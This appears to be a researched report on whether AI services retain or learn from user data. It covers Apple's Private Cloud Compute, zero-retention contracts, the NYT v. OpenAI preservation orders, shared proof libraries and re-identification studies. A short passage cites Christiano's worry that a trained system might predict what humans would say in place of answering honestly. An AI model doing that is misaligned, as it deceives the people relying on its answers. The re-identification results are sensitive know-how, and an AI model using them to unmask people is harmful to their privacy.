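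Apple can add entries to the public log but can't remove one without detection. It promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, so a phone may send data to a node whose software no outsider has yet been able to inspect. If that software secretly kept data, the entry would be lasting evidence that Apple had approved it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes further help for researchers, including rewards for finding serious flaws and source code for the program that filters a node's logs.

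### What researchers have tested

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the PCC software on a Mac and an iPhone and built their own chat program, which sent requests straight to Apple's service. The program sent each message only once, so any trace of an earlier message in a later answer would have suggested that Apple's servers had kept it. They found that answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is good evidence that the solver starts fresh with each request, but a node that secretly saved copies of requests would have passed the same test.

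They also tested how Apple limits use of the service without identifying its users. Each device gets a long-lived token and exchanges it for batches of one-time tokens, which it spends on requests. Apple signs these tokens without seeing their contents, so it can later recognize a valid token but not tell which device received it. By altering the tokens stored on a Mac, the researchers found several differences from what they expected:

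- They could use a "one-time" token between two and five times.
- A long-lived token from one Mac worked with one-time tokens from another, although Apple's documentation describes a check that should prevent this.
- The service accepted a long-lived token with a blank signature, although the published source code includes a signature check.

None of these flaws exposes what a user typed, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. But the blank signature shows that a live system can behave differently from its published code. Apple publishes only part of the source code, and outsiders can't compile that part and check that the result matches the software Apple runs. They have to study the finished programs instead, which is much harder.

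Hints could also accumulate across one person's requests if nodes kept the information that links them. Each one-time token comes with a value that shows whether it derives from a particular long-lived token, and only the node handling the request receives everything needed to check this. Someone who collected this information from the nodes could group the person's requests and count the hints, as an observer with logs can. Apple's random choice of nodes makes this harder, but the main protection is still that nodes delete the information.

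PCC does keep some state. To reject a used token, the service has to keep a record of it until it expires. Dittmar and colleagues could send about 1,000 requests a day with one long-lived token, and heavy use sometimes disabled a token for a month or two. Apple's servers must therefore track how much a token has been used, even if they keep nothing about the requests.

Users also cannot control when a request goes to PCC. The device routes requests in the background, and no setting limits it to on-device models. In the researchers' tests on a Mac, proofreading stayed on the device, while summarizing an email on request used PCC.

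### Other companies' hardware

In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA graphics processors and Intel chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the same five requirements apply and Apple must still approve all the software. But the full protections were due to be phased in over a summer preview, so early users had less protection than the finished design is meant to provide.

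Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on Google's own chips. According to The Hacker News (2025), it gives administrators no shell access to those chips and, like PCC, uses relays run by other companies to hide users' addresses. It appears to keep user data longer than PCC does. Apple deletes a request once the node has answered it, while OffSeq's *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* describes a system that discards inputs and outputs when the session ends, so hints could still add up across requests within a session.

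Google relied more on an outside audit than on public inspection when it launched the system. Ten consultants from the security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on the audit, including 64 on detailed review of selected components. According to The Hacker News, they found that timing in the relay could reveal a user's identity under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users makes it hard to match a query to a person. The auditors also found three problems with attestation. Google says the auditor confirmed that the design meets strict privacy guidelines, and promises mechanisms for deeper independent checks later.

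Meta has built a system with similar aims, called Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp.

All such systems depend on the companies that make the hardware. InfoQ (2025) quotes an online commenter who objected that the manufacturer holds the keys and could share access, willingly or under compulsion. The objection is fair for Apple's original design, in which one company makes the chips, signs the software and runs the service, although an outside observer does monitor Apple's checks on new servers. In Google's data centres, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could be used to leak data, so one dishonest or compelled manufacturer would not be enough to cause a leak.

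### Zero-data-retention contracts

Companies that build on a model through its programming interface (API) can ask for a zero-data-retention agreement. Even with one, caches may hold traces of a prompt for a short time, depending on the provider and model. The agreement may also not cover every feature a customer uses, which is easier to overlook.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | API customers with OpenAI's approval | API customers by arrangement with sales, and qualified Claude Code enterprise accounts |
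| What it doesn't cover | Features that OpenAI lists as ineligible | Code execution and consumer subscriptions, among others |
| What the company may still keep | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Safety classifier results, and data needed to comply with the law or combat misuse |
| Restrictions on models | OpenAI can exclude models for particular customers | Some models require 30 days of retention |

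Under OpenAI's zero-retention agreement, the interface does not store a response even if the developer's program requests storage. OpenAI states in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it never logs these customers' inputs and outputs. However, it warns developers that features ineligible for zero retention may still store data when the setting is on. Arkolith mentions threads, files, batches and vector stores (databases of embeddings) as features with their own storage rules.

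Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company has to enable zero retention separately for each organization. A customer with two organizations under one account could therefore have it for only one of them. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules also stated that the company keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them.

Safety is one reason for the exceptions, because some misuse can be detected only across a sequence of prompts, as Arkolith notes. Even under these agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that flag possible misuse. These results are stored information about a customer, though they can be much shorter than the conversations behind them. For its "Covered Models", Anthropic requires 30 days of retention unless it has expressly authorized an exception. Anthropic says this also affects customers with zero retention who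 use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI planned to start rolling out an option called Private Safety Processing in September 2026, to strengthen safeguards while leaving customers in control of their information.

If a contract forbids the provider from keeping user data, the customer can sue over a breach but needs some other way to discover it. Consumers usually can't get such a contract.

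### *The New York Times* v. OpenAI

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organizations later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how it used their work, but OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, recounts that in January she refused a request to make OpenAI keep everything and asked instead whether the company could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users expected deletion and that privacy laws in many places required it. By May it still hadn't said whether it would take such steps without an order. On 13 May 2025 she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if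 a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. Three days later, she denied OpenAI's request to reconsider.

According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organizations and universities, or customers on zero-retention interfaces, whose data OpenAI hadn't stored. Ordinary users who deleted their chats therefore had less protection than companies that had negotiated a contract.

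OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) sets out what happened next:

- OpenAI has to keep the data it had already set aside, with no end date.
- This excludes data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.
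- OpenAI has to go on preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the news organizations listed, wherever the requests come from.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that only a small legal and security team could access the data it had set aside, and that it would not hand the data over at that time. The order did not change which chats OpenAI could train on.

A separate dispute concerned the tens of billions of chat logs that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the news organizations asked for 120 million of them, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. It later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the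 order on 5 January 2026. Stein thought users were protected enough by the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a court order limiting use of the data. He also noted that users had given their data to OpenAI voluntarily.

Removing names leaves the rest of a conversation, and in the simulated mental health chats that was enough for a model to guess about a third of a person's profile. The court order probably protects users more than removing names does, because it limits who may see the sample and what they may do with it.

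In July 2026, the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026), and in August it told the judge that it had not violated a preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). On 2 November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle the main claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

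Whoever is right, the dispute shows how hard it is to establish what a company has stored. The plaintiffs could question OpenAI's employees under oath, so they had far more information than an ordinary user, but the two sides still disagreed about which logs the company had deleted.

### What each method proves

| Method | About the solver | About the operator | About third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
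| Testing from outside | Can detect memory but can't rule it out | Can't detect hidden logs | Can't show who has copies |
| Attested inference | Researchers can inspect the software that clears each request | Staff have no built-in way to read requests, if the hardware and software work as designed | Courts and thieves should find no stored conversations on the servers |
| Zero-retention contract | Provides no technical evidence | The customer can sue over a breach | A court finds little to preserve, apart from the exceptions |
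| Ordinary deletion policy | Provides no technical evidence | Users have to trust the company | A court can override it |

Attestation would also make it harder for a company to secretly start keeping data. If a court ordered Apple to save PCC requests, Apple would have to install different software. Users' devices would refuse to send requests to nodes running that software unless Apple added it to the public log, where researchers could notice the change. OpenAI could comply with the 2025 order without changing anything that users' devices could detect.

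Attestation covers only the servers. An email that PCC has summarized is still in the user's mailbox and the sender's, and a web search sent by an AI agent still reaches the search company.

Attestation also doesn't show how the company trained the model. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review of Apple's design, notes that the claim to keep no user data can hold if Apple uses PCC only to run models. Apple describes PCC only as a way to run models, but another company could train a model on its users' data elsewhere and then run it on attested machines.

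Attestation can provide evidence that every request starts from the same state $s_0$, but not that this state contains no information about users, i.e. that $I(U; S_0) = 0$. To establish that, outsiders would need evidence about the training data and how the company used it.

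## Can a system learn from its work without learning about its users?

An operator could keep user data out of the starting state by never training on it, but the system would then gain nothing from its own work. Drexler sketched an AI engineering system meant to avoid that loss. Its catalogue of designs grows, while the programs that use the catalogue can start every task from the same fixed state.

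### Drexler's catalogue

In the part of the system that deals with people, a chat-and-sketch program discusses the requirements with the user and holds the user's language and preference settings. Another program turns the result into a formal, essentially physical description of the task. The engineering part works from that description. Some of its programs generate designs, others test and score them, often in simulation, and a curator stores the ones that are new and perform well enough.

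Suppose a user wants a shelf bracket for her son's bedroom. The engineering part might receive only a load of 12 kilograms and a depth of 20 centimetres, while the details about her son and his bedroom stay in the chat. The curator would store a rule that gives the right thickness for any load and depth, rather than this particular bracket. Drexler notes that such a standard, adjustable form contains less information than the original design, and usually applies more widely and is easier to find again.

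Let $z_t$ be the formal description of task $t$, $y_t$ the design and $c(y_t)$ its standard form. If $V(z_t, y_t)$ is 1 when the design passes its tests, the catalogue $L_t$ follows the rule

$$L_t = \begin{cases} L_{t-1} \cup \{c(y_t)\} & \text{if } V(z_t,y_t)=1 \text{ and } c(y_t) \text{ is new},\\ L_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A system that learns as it goes uses the same kind of update rule, so knowledge about users could still build up in $L_t$. The protection comes from $c$, which discards details, and from $V$, which doesn't query the user.

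### Acceptance without approval

A user's click adds up to one bit about the user to whatever the text already reveals. A simulator gives the same verdict on a bracket whoever ordered it, so

$$I(U; V \mid Z, Y) = 0.$$

Accepting designs by machine check also helps with the worry that Kumar and Garrabrant raised. A catalogue filled by user approval collects designs that convince people, including ones whose flaws they miss. A simulator can have flaws too, and a solver that searches hard may find designs that exploit them. But the simulator's flaws don't depend on who is asking, and engineers can look for them without studying any user.

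Few everyday tasks have such a checker. No program can confirm that a letter to a landlord has the right tone. Even where a simulator exists, people choose what it measures. For the transit network that Kumar and Garrabrant imagined, a simulator could estimate travel times, but people would still have to decide how much time saved would justify a noisier street.

### A shared library of proofs

Mathematics has the most reliable checkers. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a small trusted program called the kernel checks every proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example, a one-step proof that $b = a$ if $a = b$, by the symmetry of equality. The kernel accepts the proof because the step is valid, without using any information about who wrote it. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains over 100,000 verified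 definitions and results, according to *LeanSearch v2* (2026).

Suppose an AI service proves things for customers and adds what it proves to a library that all its solvers share. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBase*, built software that does much of this with proofs that programs work correctly. One of their examples is a program that sorts whole numbers by their last digit:

1. The software takes out the step that inserts one number into a sorted list and makes it a separate function.
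2. It replaces the last-digit rule with a parameter, so that the function can insert any kind of item according to any sorting key.
3. It generalizes the related theorems in the same way, such as the one stating that the new list contains exactly the old items and the inserted one.
4. Lean checks the general version, and the software adds it to the library, merges it with a similar entry or skips it if the library already covers it.

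The resulting entry can sort patients by age or invoices by date. Nothing in it shows that somebody once cared about last digits.

Zhang and colleagues were aiming for reusable results, not privacy, but the same step serves both purposes. On three sets of test problems, a library built from unrelated programs raised the average success rate from 63.0% to 73.0%. Adding a second library, built from problems of the same kind as the test, raised it to 78.5%. The more specialized entries helped, but they would also reveal more about the work they came from.

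*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan et al., 2026) comes closer to Drexler's arrangement. The model's weights never change, and only a library of Lean-checked results persists from one problem to the next. The researchers tested the system on invented families of problems in which later theorems build on earlier ones. It solved 19.8% of the problems when the library could grow and 7.3% when they emptied the library before each problem.

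Those problems suit a library unusually well. A test on 744 competition-style theorems, which the researchers had screened for close resemblance to library entries, gives a fairer estimate of how much a full reset would reduce performance. The model solved 49.5% alone, 53.4% with eight relevant entries in its prompt, and 49.6% with eight random entries. Most of the new proofs did not copy any proof from the prompt. Such gains aren't guaranteed. *DreamProver* (2026) cites an analysis of the earlier system LEGO-Prover that found no clear evidence that its growing library helped once computing budgets were controlled.

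The system also keeps partial proofs, a queue of problems, and a store of rejected attempts with their error messages. These belong to particular problems, so an operator could delete them when a customer's work is done and still keep the library.

### What the library still reveals

A proof checker establishes that a theorem is true, but a true theorem can contain private information. If Marta's pickup code is 4071, the proof checker Lean will accept the theorem that $4071 = 3 \times 23 \times 59$. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a language model decides which details to generalize, and Lean can't detect a personal detail that the model leaves in.

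Names can also carry information about users past a proof checker, because a proof is valid whatever its author calls it. An entry named after a hospital's insulin pump would pass. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes further requirements for adding a result to Mathlib. The result should not repeat an existing one, and it should have the right level of generality and a name that fits those around it. Mathematicians use these rules to keep the library orderly, but enforcing them would also remove the hospital's name.

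The proof can carry information about the user too. If it has ten places where either of two equivalent steps would work, the choices could encode up to 10 bits, enough to identify one employee in a company of 1,000. An operator can prevent this by having a freshly reset solver prove the general statement again without seeing the original request, so that the new proof depends only on the statement.

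The statement still shows that somebody had this problem. If a library used by three pump manufacturers gains a result about dosing limits in March, each of them can guess what a competitor was working on. Knowing exactly when the result was added makes this easier. Over a year, a timestamp accurate to the minute can carry up to 19 bits of information, while the month alone carries at most 3.6. Publishing entries in monthly batches would remove most of the timing information.

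The curator's novelty test can also reveal past work. If a customer can see that the service skipped a result because the library already covers it, the customer learns that someone needed it before. This resembles the timing test on a shared prompt cache, except that the library entry never expires.

Keeping the library secret doesn't fully solve this. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) studied agents that use private "skills", stored instructions for particular kinds of work. An outsider can infer what these instructions contain by sending ordinary-looking tasks and comparing how the agent carries them out with how it works without the skill. A solver that resets after every task would make this comparison easier, because it would behave the same way each time.

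A library also contains information about people in general, since it shows which problems they find worth solving. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed this kind of leak in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He worried that a system trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a human would say, because that can be easier than learning to answer honestly. Hiding information about humans from the system could prevent this, but Christiano thought it "seems inevitable" that some would leak, since anything people make reveals something about how they think. He added that moderate leakage might be fine, though the situation would make him "quite uncomfortable".

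Christiano also objected more generally that a safety method based on hiding a fixed set of facts becomes less reliable as the system gets better at working them out. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of humans. His objection counts against relying on a curated catalogue to keep a very capable solver ignorant of people. It matters much less for privacy, because general facts about how humans reason don't identify anybody.

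### Notes and adapters for one person

Some knowledge is useful only because it concerns a particular user, so it can't go into a shared library. An operator can keep the shared model frozen and store knowledge about each person separately, as notes or as a small adapter trained only on that person's data. If the model answers Ben using only the shared weights and Ben's adapter, nothing Anna typed can affect the answer.

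Keeping users' memories separate protects one user from another, but not from someone who copies their file. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) examines "persona skills", compact notes that software distils from a person's scattered records. Because the notes work in other compatible agents without further training or access to the original records, someone who obtains them may recover sensitive facts or make an agent imitate the person's preferences and decisions in new situations.

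An adapter is harder to read than notes, but a single user's data tends to repeat the same names, addresses and employer, which makes memorization more likely.

Storing the file on the user's device keeps it off the operator's servers. If the model also runs on the device, no data needs to leave it. A larger model in a data centre needs the relevant notes with each question, so the device has to send them to the operator. A reset can clear those notes after the reply, but an operator that logs queries would still accumulate them over many requests.

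A system with a personal library also learns slowly, since one person's tasks aren't varied enough. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by having each client keep its own library of skills and send the server structured changes to those skills instead of full records of its work. Across 20 families of agent tasks, this raised success rates by up to 44.4% compared with agents that improved on their own.

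Sending changes reveals less than sending records, but a new instruction for filling in a clinic's billing form still suggests that the client is a clinic. To tailor its updates, the server also builds a model of what each client's agent can do. So the operator accumulates some knowledge of each client.

### Removing personal details

A company can also try to remove identifying details from user data before training on it. Most tools for this mask names, phone numbers and similar items. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 anonymization tools on invented texts based on US census records. A language model then tried to work out who each text described. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other details to narrow the person down to a group of fewer than five people in the United States.

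None of the tools eliminated the risk. It was 44% when identifiers appeared in their usual form and 69% when they appeared in unusual forms. Microsoft's Azure tool reduced the risk most but often removed too much of the text. Tools based on language models struck a better balance between reducing the risk and preserving the text. An average user would face a lower risk than these rates, because the researchers chose people whose details made them easy to single out.

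Web search makes it easier to identify people from text without their names. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 interviews about work, based on public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked AI models to identify each person. The five best setups succeeded in 47 to 48% of cases. Without web search, three open-weight models identified 15 to 28% from what they had learned in training.

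Wen and Li then tested further protection on 143 interviews, all of which at least one model had already identified.

| Change to the interviews | Share of text changed | Identified, average of 12 setups | Identified, best setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Automatic masking of names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
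| Removing passages that a trained model marked as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing personal details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking did little because ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and its dates, were enough to identify people. False details worked better, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

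These people had chosen to be public, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary users. Wen and Li also searched for the participants in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the matches, because the true identities aren't public. If all of them are right, the same rate would identify 34,000 of a million chat users, though most chats probably contain less about someone's career than an interview about work does.

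### Rewriting the training data

A company can also have a language model rewrite each record and train only on the rewritten versions. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) compared this with other methods in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, using 5,000 invented medical records. They added 100 records of fictional patients, each with a made-up medicine such as "Mabsartinib", and repeated some of them up to 64 times. After training, they tested how strongly the model associated each patient with their medicine.

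| Method | Leakage of the planted medicines | Effect on what the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Training directly on the records | Among the highest | Best results |
| Masking names, addresses and similar details | About as high as direct training | Varied |
| Training with differential privacy | Low, even after 64 copies | Worse than most other methods |
| Paraphrasing each record | In between | In between |
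| Replacing rare details while rewriting | Lower than plain paraphrasing | Usually better than plain paraphrasing |

Masking failed because the software removed details like names and addresses but left the medicine in. The last method was the most balanced. In it, a model found details rare enough to identify the patient and replaced them with plausible fictional ones. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, leakage stayed low even for records that appeared 64 times.

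This protection is not guaranteed, because the rewriting model may miss a revealing detail, and the operator keeps the original records until it deletes them. Rewriting can also introduce falsehoods that a model then learns. In the researchers' example, a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay was taking Mabsartinib, and the rewritten record replaced it with imatinib, a real cancer drug. A model trained on many such records could learn to associate imatinib with those conditions.

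Checking the rewritten text doesn't show how well it will work as training data. A language model's privacy ratings of the rewritten records closely matched the measured leakage (a correlation of 0.89), but the records it rated higher for quality tended to produce less capable models (a correlation of −0.64).

Some companies share synthetic text instead of a model. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data with differential privacy, this text can also leak information about the records used to make it. An outsider who sees only the synthetic text can sometimes tell from how often certain short phrases occur whether a particular record was used.

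### What forgetting users costs

Companies have a commercial reason to keep learning from users. Krčo and colleagues cite the view that training on chatbot conversations creates a lasting competitive advantage. A proof checker or a set of software tests can replace only part of what companies learn from users. Tests can show whether a code suggestion works, but not whether the programmer wanted a suggestion at that moment. Cursor's Tab model learned this from the edits users accepted and rejected. Differentially private counts of users' decisions could provide some of the same information.

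Personal help suffers more, because averages can't replace facts about one user. Yang and colleagues found that a uniform library doesn't suit clients with different needs, which fits Shah's view that useful systems need to know what people want. Users can repeat the missing facts in each session, but this takes effort and adds to the operator's logs.

Resets also make it harder to detect misuse that someone spreads over many sessions. A person planning an attack on a water plant could ask about pump controllers on Monday, remote access on Thursday and staff shifts the week after. Each question might look like ordinary work, and a monitor that sees one session at a time cannot connect them.

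A monitor that kept records could combine weak hints about a person's intentions, just as combining 401 hints gave 98% accuracy in the example of the user with young children. But records that reveal a dangerous project can also reveal a pregnancy or an illness.

If 100 of a million users have dangerous plans, a monitor that is right 98% of the time would catch about 98 of them and wrongly flag about 20,000 other people. Staff would need more information to tell the two groups apart, and would probably want to read the conversations.

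An operator could store only the running count, which fits in 10 bits per user, and delete the text. Anthropic does something similar for customers with zero-retention agreements when it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. But a score for how dangerous someone seems is itself a sensitive record, and a wrongly flagged user would have no transcript to use in their defence. The operator also couldn't search past conversations for kinds of misuse it learned about later.
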